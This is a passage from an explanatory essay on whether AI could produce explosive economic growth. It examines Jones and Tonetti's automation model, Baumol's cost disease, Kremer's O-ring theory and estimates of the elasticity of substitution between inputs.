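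Jones and Tonetti then imagined that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving at their historical pace but never took over another task. This turns the economy into a version of Baumol's example. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of productivity growth disappears.

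The loss is smaller within individual sectors: 28% in agriculture after freezing automation in 1950, and 20% in computers, 57% in motor vehicles and 50% in both retail and software after freezing it in 1987. A later freeze leaves less time for losses to build up. The exercise assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same rate, although they would probably have changed direction if they couldn't automate anything new. The 87% figure therefore measures how much growth relied on new automation, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a real ban.

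### The ChatGPT estimates

Government statistics don't record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool first listed 100 or more essential tasks for each sector. Each had to be a task that people could do and that existed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in different decades, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

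Jones and Tonetti called this measure the "key 'weak link'" in their results when they published version 0.3 in January 2026. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are. Consistency would help, but a model could give the same wrong answer every time. A correct answer is also hard to define, because a sector has no natural list of 100 equally important tasks.

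The robustness checks in version 0.4 show how much depends on these estimates. For private business they are:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

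A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. Changing σ moves the figures a lot, but automation still accounts for most of the growth. Halving the automation rate weakens the results more, because it cuts the machines' minimum lead from 3.6 points to 0.1. We can then no longer conclude from the accounting that machines improved much faster than people, though they still might have, since 0.1 is only a lower bound. The main historical finding also depends on ChatGPT's estimates being roughly right, and nobody has yet checked them against an independent measure.

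### Two simulations of the future

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, the whole economy improves like the computer industry, and the gap is 9.5 points. Both simulations assume that people get 0.5% better at their own tasks each year, a rate that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

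Each simulation has three versions, which differ in what happens to the last human tasks:

| Last human tasks | AI continues the historical pattern | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after many decades | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
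| People always do 3% of tasks | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% | Growth rises much faster, then falls towards 0.5% |

Infinite income is impossible. The model produces it because it leaves out limits, such as land or energy, that would stop the acceleration. In the versions where people always do some tasks, Baumol's argument eventually holds. Capital's share of income falls to zero, and the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining work.

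The middle row depends on how strongly progress feeds back into more progress. Jones and Tonetti measure this with

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θ<sub>L</sub> + θ<sub>K</sub> × s/(1 − s))

The first fraction, set at one third, measures how much additional research adds to the stock of ideas, given that ideas get harder to find. θ<sub>L</sub> measures how much new ideas improve people, θ<sub>K</sub> measures how much they improve machines, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 36%. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, but if Φ is below one, growth per person settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

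Φ is 2.06 in the computer simulation and 0.95 in the historical one. With population growth of 1%, a Φ of 0.95 gives the 19% long-run growth in the table, but 0.90 would give 9% and 0.98 would give 49%. Whether long-run growth counts as explosive therefore depends on small differences in Φ, and the data are too rough to measure them.

The historical simulation is more reliable for the next few decades, because the three versions stay almost identical for 75 years. Its results have also changed little between revisions. By 2060, income per person is 19% above its previous trend in version 0.3, 13% above in version 0.4, and 15% above in Jones's May slides.

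The computer simulation has changed much more. In version 0.4, growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040, and income in 2050 is 7.4 times the old trend. In the newer slides, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, and income in 2050 is 23.5 times the trend. These newer figures imply average growth of about 25% a year during the 2040s, close to Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. So a model built around weak links can produce near-explosive growth within a few decades if machines improve fast enough.

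The dates are only illustrative. The computer simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at more than 4%, about twice the rate the United States had. If the whole economy did not begin to improve like computers until 2030, the explosion would presumably come later.

Bayesian Investor accepts much of this framework but expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. The post argues that data ending between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show the effect of AI that can learn many tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and caring for a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires, and thinks energy would then limit growth more than labour. The disagreement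 is mostly about when machines will take over the last human tasks, which Baumol's argument cannot settle because it assumes that a slow sector exists.

### Aiming research at the slow tasks

Coey and Besiroglu both expect inventors to concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, a response that Jones and Tonetti's model does not allow for. If AI made office work cheap but did physical work poorly, for example, manufactured goods and buildings would become relatively expensive, and investors would spend heavily on automating their production.

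Jones and Tonetti's estimates support Clancy's reply that this incentive is nothing new. Machines have taken over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950, and the rate has slowed slightly since 2000. Inventors had good reason to automate expensive human work throughout that time, so the historical rate already includes the effect of directed research. Treating that effect as a reason to expect faster automation would count it twice.

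Directed research can speed things up only if AI makes it more productive or much more plentiful. Besiroglu argues that AI will do both. AI would take over many tasks at once and let computing power replace some of engineers' ingenuity, and investors can add computing power far faster than a country can raise more engineers. Besiroglu expects the economy to have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%.

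Shulman adds a reason why the effect of earlier computers on growth may be a poor guide to AI's. Those computers were so much less powerful than human brains that even doubling their number added almost nothing to the world's thinking capacity. They were also good at only a few things, such as arithmetic, and the economy soon had more arithmetic than it could use. On this view, computers had little effect on growth because they did too few tasks, and AI would change that if it could do most tasks. This plausibly explains why growth stayed steady, but it doesn't show that growth will speed up. Jones and Tonetti find that automation has accelerated substantially in software, which is a little evidence that it might.

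Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing each task, alongside people and machines. Companies could build them quickly, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. But digital workers relieve a shortage only in tasks they can do, so they would not help with the kindergarten class unless an AI could run one. In the existing model, machines can already replace people completely in the tasks digital workers can do, so adding digital workers mainly changes how fast the supply of machine labour grows.

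AI might also help people do the slow tasks instead of replacing them. Coey notes that many people already use it this way, and that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out. Such help would weaken Baumol's first premise. If AI tools made teachers and electricians 3% more productive each year, the economy could keep growing at 3% even if people did those jobs forever. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.5% is therefore a serious limitation. They reason that a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than one in 1950. That is likely true, but it doesn't show how much better graduates could become at the remaining tasks with AI's help.

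### Growth after a bottleneck gives way

Besiroglu also argues that a severe bottleneck could make explosive growth more likely, because progress accumulates in other sectors and raises output quickly once the bottleneck eases. In the two-sector example, suppose AI starts to improve care in year 50, and ten years later care is as productive as goods production. Output would rise from 81 units each of care and goods to 295, or almost 14% a year for a decade. If the same change began in year 100, output would rise from 95 units of each to about 1,290, or nearly 30% a year. Growth would be faster in the second case because factories would have had another fifty years to improve.

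Growth during the burst also depends on how quickly care catches up. If catching up took fifty years from year 100 instead of ten, growth would average about 8% a year. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of how slow this can be. A self-driving vehicle won the American military's desert race in 2005, and more than twenty years later most drivers are still human. In all of these cases, growth returns to 3% once care has caught up.

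Besiroglu's two arguments also partly work against each other. If inventors concentrate on care because goods are already cheap, they will put less effort into making goods even cheaper. Less progress then builds up behind the bottleneck, so the eventual burst is smaller.

Clancy's historical objection applies here too. Machines have taken over unloading ships, calculation and much assembly-line work, all of which once needed many people, but none of these changes produced a visible burst in national growth. The effect of each may have been too small to notice because many other tasks still needed people. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth likewise explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

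### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for early signs of such an acceleration. He was testing for a singularity, a point after which advances in computing make growth accelerate sharply. Before a singularity, capital, and computers in particular, should take a growing share of income or investment, and productivity should grow faster. Nordhaus found that most of the signs were missing and concluded that a singularity was not near.

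More recent data are mixed. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. Nordhaus's test requires such a rise, but it could have other causes, such as companies gaining more power to raise prices. By contrast, the share going to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Income per person shows no lasting departure from its 2% growth trend. These figures give little sign of an approaching singularity, but they mostly describe the economy before companies began to use capable AI widely.

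Shulman suggests that the computer industry's revenue might give an earlier sign. In the past, each doubling of the world's computing power has raised that revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. If AI can do a growing share of all work, the increase should rise towards a full doubling or more. This would suggest that computers were getting past the diminishing returns that Baumol's argument predicts. It still would not show whether machines will ever do the last few human tasks, and in the historical simulation, national growth figures would not show that for another 75 years.

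## The O-ring argument that one failed step spoils the product

In Baumol's argument, a slow sector holds back growth even if everyone in it does a good job. Bad work can hold back output too. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded soon after launch because cold weather had stiffened its O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The crew died even though thousands of other components had worked. Kremer (1993) built a model of production around this kind of failure in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*.

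### Kremer's model

A product in the model needs n tasks, and a different worker does each one. Kremer defines a worker's quality, q, as the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who always leaves small flaws that cost 5% of the value. It could also describe someone who does perfect work 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. If workers make mistakes independently of one another, then

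output = k<sup>α</sup> × n × B × (q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>n</sub>)

Here k is the amount of capital, α measures how much extra capital helps, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes.

With ten tasks at 99% quality, the product keeps 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%, of its maximum value. If one task falls to 50%, the product keeps about 46%. The other nine workers do their tasks as well as before, but their work is now worth about half as much. Adding people to the weak task doesn't help, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef.

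Multiplication turns small differences in skill into large differences in output. A team with 95% quality in each of ten tasks keeps 60% of the maximum value, while a team with 99% quality keeps 90%. Kremer suggests that this helps explain why rich countries are so much richer than poor ones. It may also explain why secretaries at major law firms earn more than those at local ones. A team that rarely makes mistakes gains the most from another careful member, so it will pay the most for one.

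The number of tasks is partly a matter of description. Kremer points out that a waiter could be described as having one task with a quality of 97%, or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) with a quality of about 99% each, and the output would be the same. Splitting a process into more steps on paper therefore doesn't make it more fragile, but adding things that can go wrong does, as when a factory switches from bicycles to cars.

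### Three ideas that people confuse with the O-ring

Writers on AI often use the O-ring as an example of bottlenecks in general. Jones lists it alongside supply chains during Covid-19 and the ASML machines that make computer chips. The other two are shortages, whereas Challenger had all the O-rings it needed. The car example in Conversable Economist is closer to strict fixed proportions, where output rises only if the scarcest input improves. In Kremer's formula, by contrast, a 1% improvement in any task raises output by 1%, however bad the other tasks are.

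The elasticity of substitution between task qualities in Kremer's formula is exactly one, so the tasks aren't complements in the sense of having an elasticity below one. The gains from raising quality run out because quality cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose AI makes nine of ten equally important tasks perfect and leaves the tenth unchanged. In the O-ring model, "perfect" means that the nine tasks are done without mistakes, while in the next two rows of the table it means that they are available in unlimited quantity. In Baumol's case, the nine tasks keep getting cheaper.

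| Idea | What holds output back | Effect of perfecting nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring | Mistakes in any task | The product goes from 90% to 99% of its maximum value if every task started at 99% quality, or from 35% to 90% if every task started at 90% |
| Fixed proportions | The scarcest task | None |
| Complements in quantity | Mainly the scarcest task | Output rises to a ceiling, about 2.7 times the starting level with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 |
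| Baumol's cost disease | The rising relative cost of the slow task | The tenth task takes up nearly all spending, and growth falls towards that task's rate of improvement |

These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. With fixed proportions, output could rise tenfold if the workers from the other nine tasks moved to the tenth and were equally good at it.

The O-ring gain depends on how unreliable the work was to begin with. A process that already delivers 90% of its maximum value can gain at most 11% from better quality. Explosive growth in such a process would have to come from making much more of the product, making it more cheaply or inventing something better.

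### How workers use the time that automation frees

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) applied Kremer's formula to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among many tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, explain the model step by step. A worker with h hours spreads them evenly over n tasks, so each has quality a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines do k tasks with quality θ, each remaining task gets h/(n − k) hours. Output rises if

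θ<sup>k</sup> × (a × h/(n − k))<sup>n − k</sup> > (a × h/n)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose a worker spends an hour on each of a job's two tasks. If a machine does one task just as well, the worker can spend both hours on the other, which doubles its quality and therefore doubles output. A machine that did the task only 60% as well would still raise output by 20%, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

Quality cannot double if it is already close to its upper limit. A lawyer might keep improving a legal strategy for days, but a solder joint that already holds 99% of the time cannot become twice as reliable. If quality means the chance of avoiding a mistake, and a worker already avoids one 90% of the time, extra time can raise output by at most 11%.

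According to *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task often makes people better at related tasks, so workers may keep doing some work that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a related group therefore adds little or nothing to output, but automating the rest adds more.

Popular measures of a job's "exposure" to AI add up the tasks that AI could do or speed up. Forecasts based on them often treat tasks as if automating one had no effect on the value of the others. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such forecasts overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor similarly argued that making some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster raises the value of the human steps that remain. Partial automation can therefore raise wages.

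Higher wages don't guarantee more jobs, though. Imas and a co-author imagine ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten, but customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm needs just one worker. Jobs with few tasks are also more vulnerable. A firm that spends $10 million automating one of twenty tasks still has to employ someone for the other nineteen, while automating the last human task saves the whole wage. Truck drivers may therefore be at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants score higher on exposure.

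This makes wages hard to forecast. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans warns that as full automation gets closer, the worker's contribution may become more valuable while the firm's alternative to the worker also improves. Pay could rise for years and then fall abruptly. Firms can also split or combine jobs after automating part of them. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that ignoring this can bias exposure-based estimates in either direction.

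### Whether a whole economy is an O-ring

The O-ring argument for a slow takeoff is that most valuable products need many tasks to go well, and AI will do some of these superbly while others stay unreliable or depend on people. Because one bad result spoils the product, the total gain would stay small until the last weak tasks improve. Conversable Economist accordingly argues that the question is which factors other than AI will limit growth.

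The argument's first step is plausible for many individual products but much harder to extend to a whole economy. If an entire economy worked this way, halving the quality of haircuts would halve the value of its steel. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin give O-ring reasoning about 80% of the weight for AI's effect on an individual worker, but only 20 to 30% for a whole economy. These are informal guesses from a podcast, but Benzell and Fradkin reason sensibly that an economy has more ways to substitute and reorganise than one person does.

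*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an earlier paper by Jones, combines both patterns. Production inputs are complements, so a problem at one point in a supply chain can reduce output a lot. But consumers can easily switch between finished products, so GDP depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy. If AI greatly improved some products and left others unchanged, consumers could buy more of the improved ones.

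The O-ring argument is more convincing for inputs that almost every firm shares. Kremer gives electricity, water, transport, communications and policing as examples, and notes that markets may not fix them even when the benefits would be large. If the quality of machine maintenance and accounting both fell by half across an economy, output would fall by 75% in the model. The gain from better skills in every other task would fall by the same proportion, so people would have less reason to acquire them. If AI makes a shared input more reliable, both output and the gain from better skills rise.

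### Repairing or bypassing the weak step

Kremer's formula does not allow for fixing mistakes, but many factories can fix them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that soldered motor cables. It failed in two of 324 operations, and each repair took about 47 seconds, compared with about 53 minutes to make a whole motor. The repairs added about 0.5% to the trial's production time. The robot increased the capacity of its stage by 81 to 99%, but the estimated gain for the whole factory process was about 5%. The stage had taken a tenth of the production time, so the other stages limited the gain far more than the robot's mistakes did.

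Checking work early also limits the damage from a failed step. Kremer describes how Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A bad start therefore wasted only the assistant's time.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a weak step. If a step works half the time and someone can tell when it has worked, seven independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. In the ten-task example, this would raise the product from 46% of its maximum value back to about 90%. But the attempts must take little time and money, and they must not all fail for the same reason. Challenger's booster joints had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold stiffened both. Similarly, a second copy of an AI model may miss the same mistakes as the first.

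A firm can sometimes avoid a bad supplier. McDonald's couldn't buy good enough beef in Russia, and the rules barred it from importing any, so it arranged its own production. Kremer adds that such firms take on a longer chain of tasks, any of which can go wrong. Bypassing a bottleneck becomes much harder when the law forbids the alternatives, which is why trade restrictions are so costly in Kremer's model.

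### Whether AI improves every task at once

The O-ring argument for a slow takeoff usually assumes that AI leaves some tasks behind. If AI improved all of them together, the same multiplication of task qualities would produce large gains. Raising ten tasks from 90% to 99% quality increases the product's value from 35% to 90% of its maximum. Making nine tasks flawless and leaving the tenth at 90% would produce almost exactly the same gain.

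Better reliability could also make more complicated products possible. A product with a thousand tasks would almost never succeed if each task had a 99% chance of going well, but it would succeed about 90% of the time if each had a 99.99% chance. In Kremer's model, firms with more reliable workers choose products with more tasks for this reason.

Current AI is good at some steps and poor at others next to them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects automation, using a model in which AI can do several consecutive steps and a person checks only the final result. A data scientist might let AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then check only the report. Adding a step to this chain requires no more checking but makes failure more likely. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step chain succeeds only 35% of the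 time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. Better AI may therefore change little until it is reliable enough for long chains, at which point firms reorganise a lot of work at once.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on actual AI use. People used AI for consecutive steps much more often than they would by chance. When two workflows had the same share of steps that AI could do, people used AI less in the one where those steps were more scattered. A language model supplied the order of steps for many occupations, but the pattern also held in business processes whose order practitioners had recorded. The evidence supports sceptics who say that scattered weak steps slow adoption. But the gains may come in jumps, so sceptics have less reason to assume that adoption will stay slow.

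### When one good route is enough

Some goals can be reached if any one of several approaches works. Economists call this a strongest-link structure because the best approach determines the result. Davidson applies the idea to AI research. If ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Making one approach perfect guarantees success, so improving the other nine would add nothing.

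Benzell gives the example of reaching orbit. The shuttle could not fly safely without working O-rings, but there are now several other ways to get to space, each with its own weak links, so a failed component can destroy one rocket without stopping spaceflight. Suppose three rocket designs each have one bad component and only a 46% chance of success. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one reaches orbit is 84%.

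Adding routes to a goal helps less when the routes share a step, such as a slow trial that every new drug must pass. Trying many routes also takes more resources, and some goals allow only one attempt.

One way to tell these structures apart is to improve two steps, first separately and then together. Suppose both start at half of their maximum:

| Structure | Start | One step perfect | Both steps perfect |
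|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring: both must go well | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Fixed proportions: the smaller quantity sets output | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Strongest link: either independent route is enough | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Improving one step makes the other more valuable to improve in an O-ring process, but less valuable in a strongest-link process, just as a better pilot reduces the need for a backup pilot. Firms could test for this difference on steps they can change, but nobody can test for it across a whole economy.

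Records of past failures provide an easier test. If defective parts usually lead to scrapped products, the process resembles an O-ring. If staff usually repair them, defects mostly cause delays, and if another supplier or method usually takes over, the process is closer to a strongest link. Wages are weaker evidence. Kremer's model correctly predicts that well-paid workers in different occupations cluster in the same firms, but Benzell and Fradkin point out that profit sharing or a sense of fairness could produce the same pattern.

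## How easily one input replaces another, and how much a bottleneck costs

Fixed proportions and Kremer's formula are two points on a scale of how easily one input replaces another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this ease. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%.

Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5% more machines per worker, which is too little to offset the higher wages, so labour's share of their spending rises. If σ is 2, they use about 20% more machines per worker and labour's share falls. Inputs are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

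The standard production function keeps σ constant. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, trace it to a 1956 paper by Robert Solow. If x and z are the amounts of two inputs, and everything is a multiple of its present level, then

output = (s × x<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − s) × z<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here s is the share of spending that goes to x today, and ρ is 1 − 1/σ. As σ falls towards zero, the formula approaches fixed proportions. When σ is one, it becomes x<sup>s</sup> × z<sup>1 − s</sup>, so 1% more of x always raises output by s%.

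### The ceiling on output

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so x<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks as x grows. At a σ of 0.5, for instance, ρ is −1 and x<sup>ρ</sup> is simply 1/x. If AI made x unlimited, the first term would vanish. With z still at its present level, output would rise to

ceiling = (1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

times its present level. At a σ of 0.5 the ceiling is just 1/(1 − s), and the production function is Amdahl's law with spending in place of time. An input with 30% of spending then has the same 1.43-fold limit as instant discovery had in the drug example.

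Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of American output. Unlimited software would raise output by about 0.9% if σ were 0.3, the value they prefer, by about 2% if it were 0.5, and by 6% if it were 0.75. In a May 2026 talk, Jones said that infinite software would make Americans "just 2% richer", which corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

Their other example is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. About two-thirds of output goes to labour, and they suppose half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by about 19% at a σ of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level at 0.75. A 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, which would almost double the American growth rate but fall far short of explosive growth.

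These calculations assume the displaced workers stay idle. If all of them could do the remaining human work equally well, the supply of that work would double, and the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. The software example covers only what people buy as software today. If cheap software let machines take over accounting or medical diagnosis, s would have to include spending on those too.

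### When 5% of tasks remain

Jones and Tonetti also imagine that machines become unlimited in 95% of tasks but never take over the other 5%. If those remaining tasks account for 5% of spending today, σ makes an enormous difference to the ceiling. Output in this table is a multiple of its present level:

| σ | Output after a tenfold increase in the other tasks | Output after a thousandfold increase | Ceiling | Average growth if output reached the ceiling in 20 years |
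|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.6% a year |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 | 16% a year |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 220 | 1,090 | 42% a year |

These ceilings leave room for explosive growth. With a σ of 0.5, the 20-fold rise in output would meet Davidson's threshold of 30% annual growth if it took about 11 years instead of 20. Even with a σ of 0.3, output could grow by 30% a year for almost five years. A sceptic who uses this argument to rule out explosive growth also has to show that automation would be slow.

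Output may also never come close to a high ceiling. If σ is 0.7, machines would have to do far more than a thousand times as much work as they do today for output to get near its ceiling of 1,090 times today's level.

The 5% figure needs care because the formula uses shares of spending, while people usually talk about shares of tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people now do 19% of tasks in American private business but receive 58% of the income. If the last 5% of tasks are typical of the tasks people do now, they account for about 15% of spending, which makes the ceiling much lower.

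Moving workers has the opposite effect. If everyone who now does the 19% could do the last 5% equally well, 3.8 times as much labour would be available for those tasks, and the ceiling would be 3.8 times as high:

| σ | Ceiling if the last tasks take 5% of spending | Ceiling if they take 15% | Ceiling if they take 15% and displaced workers help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.6 | 25 |
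| 0.7 | 1,090 | 80 | 305 |

The last column is optimistic because not every programmer would make a good nurse. It shows that retraining could matter as much as the exact share of tasks that machines leave to people.

In the formula, the same ceiling applies to any input whose supply stays fixed. The formula therefore does not support Bayesian Investor's argument that σ stops mattering once the weak links are something other than human labour, such as energy. A better reason for optimism is that an economy can build power plants much faster than it can raise new workers, so the ceiling would rise as the supply of energy grew.

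### Estimates of σ between capital and labour

No one has measured σ directly for all the tasks in an economy, but economists have spent decades estimating it between capital and labour. Most of the evidence suggests that this value is below one.

The broadest evidence comes from Gechert and colleagues, who collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but that is probably too high. Less precise estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish results large enough to be statistically significant. Correcting for this bias cut the average to 0.5.

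Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies with better methods, and the estimate fell to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 0.6. They admit that the choice of best methods is subjective, but the estimate is 0.3 even if the only preferences are for comparing industries instead of countries and for using information about how firms choose capital as well as labour.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American factories in areas with different wages. If σ is high, factories should use much more capital per worker where wages are high. But wages and capital per worker might both be high because local factories use unusual technology, so Oberfield and Raval also used wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate, and got similar results.

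For a single factory, they found a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. For American manufacturing as a whole it was higher, at 0.5 to 0.7, because when wages rise, products that need a lot of labour become more expensive and customers switch to products that need less. This switching accounted for about a third of all substitution.

Jones and Tonetti also cite Young (2025), *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, for estimates of around 0.4 to 0.5. Young used American industry data and treated materials as a separate input alongside capital and labour.

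Some economists have found much higher values of σ. Oberfield and Raval mention one estimate of 1.25, based on differences in capital prices between countries, and Thomas Piketty's range of 1.3 to 1.6. National statistics alone can't show which estimates are right, because firms may buy more machines per worker either when machines become cheaper or when new technology makes them more useful. But most of the evidence, and the studies that deal with this problem best, support a σ below one.

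### Why σ between tasks should be lower

Jones and Tonetti need σ between tasks, and they treat estimates of σ between capital and labour as upper bounds on it. When wages rise, a firm can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, or it can hand some human tasks over to machines. The estimates for capital and labour include both responses, but only the first is substitution between tasks, so these estimates should be larger than σ between tasks.

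Taken literally, this suggests 0.3 is too high, since Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks equal to Gechert and colleagues' estimate for capital and labour. Bayesian Investor quotes 0.2, apparently from a newer version of their paper. With 5% of spending on the remaining tasks, a σ of 0.2 would lower the ceiling from 3.6 to 2.1.

The upper bound is less reliable for AI than it looks, because it is based on how easily machines replace people in general. The example of unlimited cognitive work depends instead on how easily cognitive work replaces everything else. We can't infer that from how factories respond to wages. Better planning might save a builder many hours of physical work, but unlimited legal advice might save none.

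### Computers' share of income

Jones and Tonetti find further evidence for a low σ in computers' falling share of income. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share would have risen as it became cheaper. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but later fell to 3.0%. The fall suggests that computing became cheaper faster than firms found valuable uses for more of it, as we would expect if σ were below one.

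The decline in computers' share of income is far too small to support a σ of 0.3 by itself. Suppose the economy's computing power has grown a thousandfold relative to output since 2000. If computers still did only the tasks they did then, a σ of 0.3 would have cut their share by a factor of ten million. The share actually fell by about 30%, which would imply a σ of about 0.95.

Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference, because computers' share of income rises as computers take over new tasks and falls as computing gets cheaper. The share suggests that σ is below one, but calculating how far below also requires knowing how quickly computers took over new tasks.

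### Short-run and long-run substitution

Substitution takes time. A restaurant can't replace its waiters the week after wages rise, but a new restaurant can open with ordering screens. Oberfield and Raval followed individual factories and estimated a σ of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. With 5% of spending on the remaining tasks, going from the short-run σ to the long-run σ would raise the ceiling from 2.2 to 4.7.

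Over still longer periods, firms can choose among techniques or invent new ones. Each technique may need fixed proportions of machines and workers, but a firm that can choose from many is much more flexible than any one technique allows. In 1955, Hendrik Houthakker showed that a whole economy can have a σ of one even if every firm in it has a σ of zero. Jones made a related argument in 2005, treating techniques as ideas that people discover. In his model, σ is low for any one technique but equals one across all of them if productivity follows a particular distribution, in which very productive techniques are rare but not too rare.

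Oberfield and Raval reach a more cautious conclusion about new technology. In their model, if σ is below one in the short run, inventors' responses to prices bring it closer to one in the long run but not above it. For a takeoff, the relevant value probably lies between the short-run and long-run values, because ten or twenty years is long enough to redesign a factory but perhaps not to find every useful technique.

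Much of the long-run substitution between capital and labour happens when machines take over human tasks. Jones and Tonetti model that process separately, so they have good reason to use a low σ between tasks. Someone who treats all labour as a single input should use a higher σ, but should not then add the gains from automating more tasks, because that would count much of the same substitution twice.

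### From small changes to very large ones

The published estimates are based on modest price differences, but a takeoff might make some inputs thousands of times more plentiful. Oberfield and Raval acknowledge in a footnote that even their calculation of how faster wage growth would have affected labour's share extrapolates from a local estimate.

Economists can learn little about what happens at the extremes from output data collected in ordinary times. In the example with 5% of spending on the remaining tasks, doubling all the others would multiply output by 1.85 if σ were 0.3 and by 1.92 if it were 0.7. An economist could easily miss that difference, but the ceilings on output differ by a factor of 300.

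A constant σ is also a convenient assumption. Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, derive formulas in which σ changes with, for example, the amount of capital per worker. σ could rise or fall. General-purpose robots might make it easier to replace one kind of work with another. But a household that already has all the films it wants can't replace food with more films, however cheap they become. Coey, using examples from research, doubts that the parameters of growth models will stay the same as AI advances, and the same doubt applies to σ.

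Shares of spending will move too. Suppose the last human tasks take 5% of spending today, and the supply of everything else grows tenfold. The human tasks' share would rise to 12% if σ were 0.7, to 34% if it were 0.5, and to 92% if it were 0.3. Economists could use these shifts in spending to estimate σ during a takeoff if they could also measure how quickly machines took over new tasks.

Treating each task's share separately may also be a mistake. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell gives the example of someone who has to explain an idea by email and then discuss it on a video call. If AI wrote the email, the sender would have to learn its wording before the call, so AI would save no time until it could do both. In such cases the gains arrive later and more suddenly than the formula predicts.

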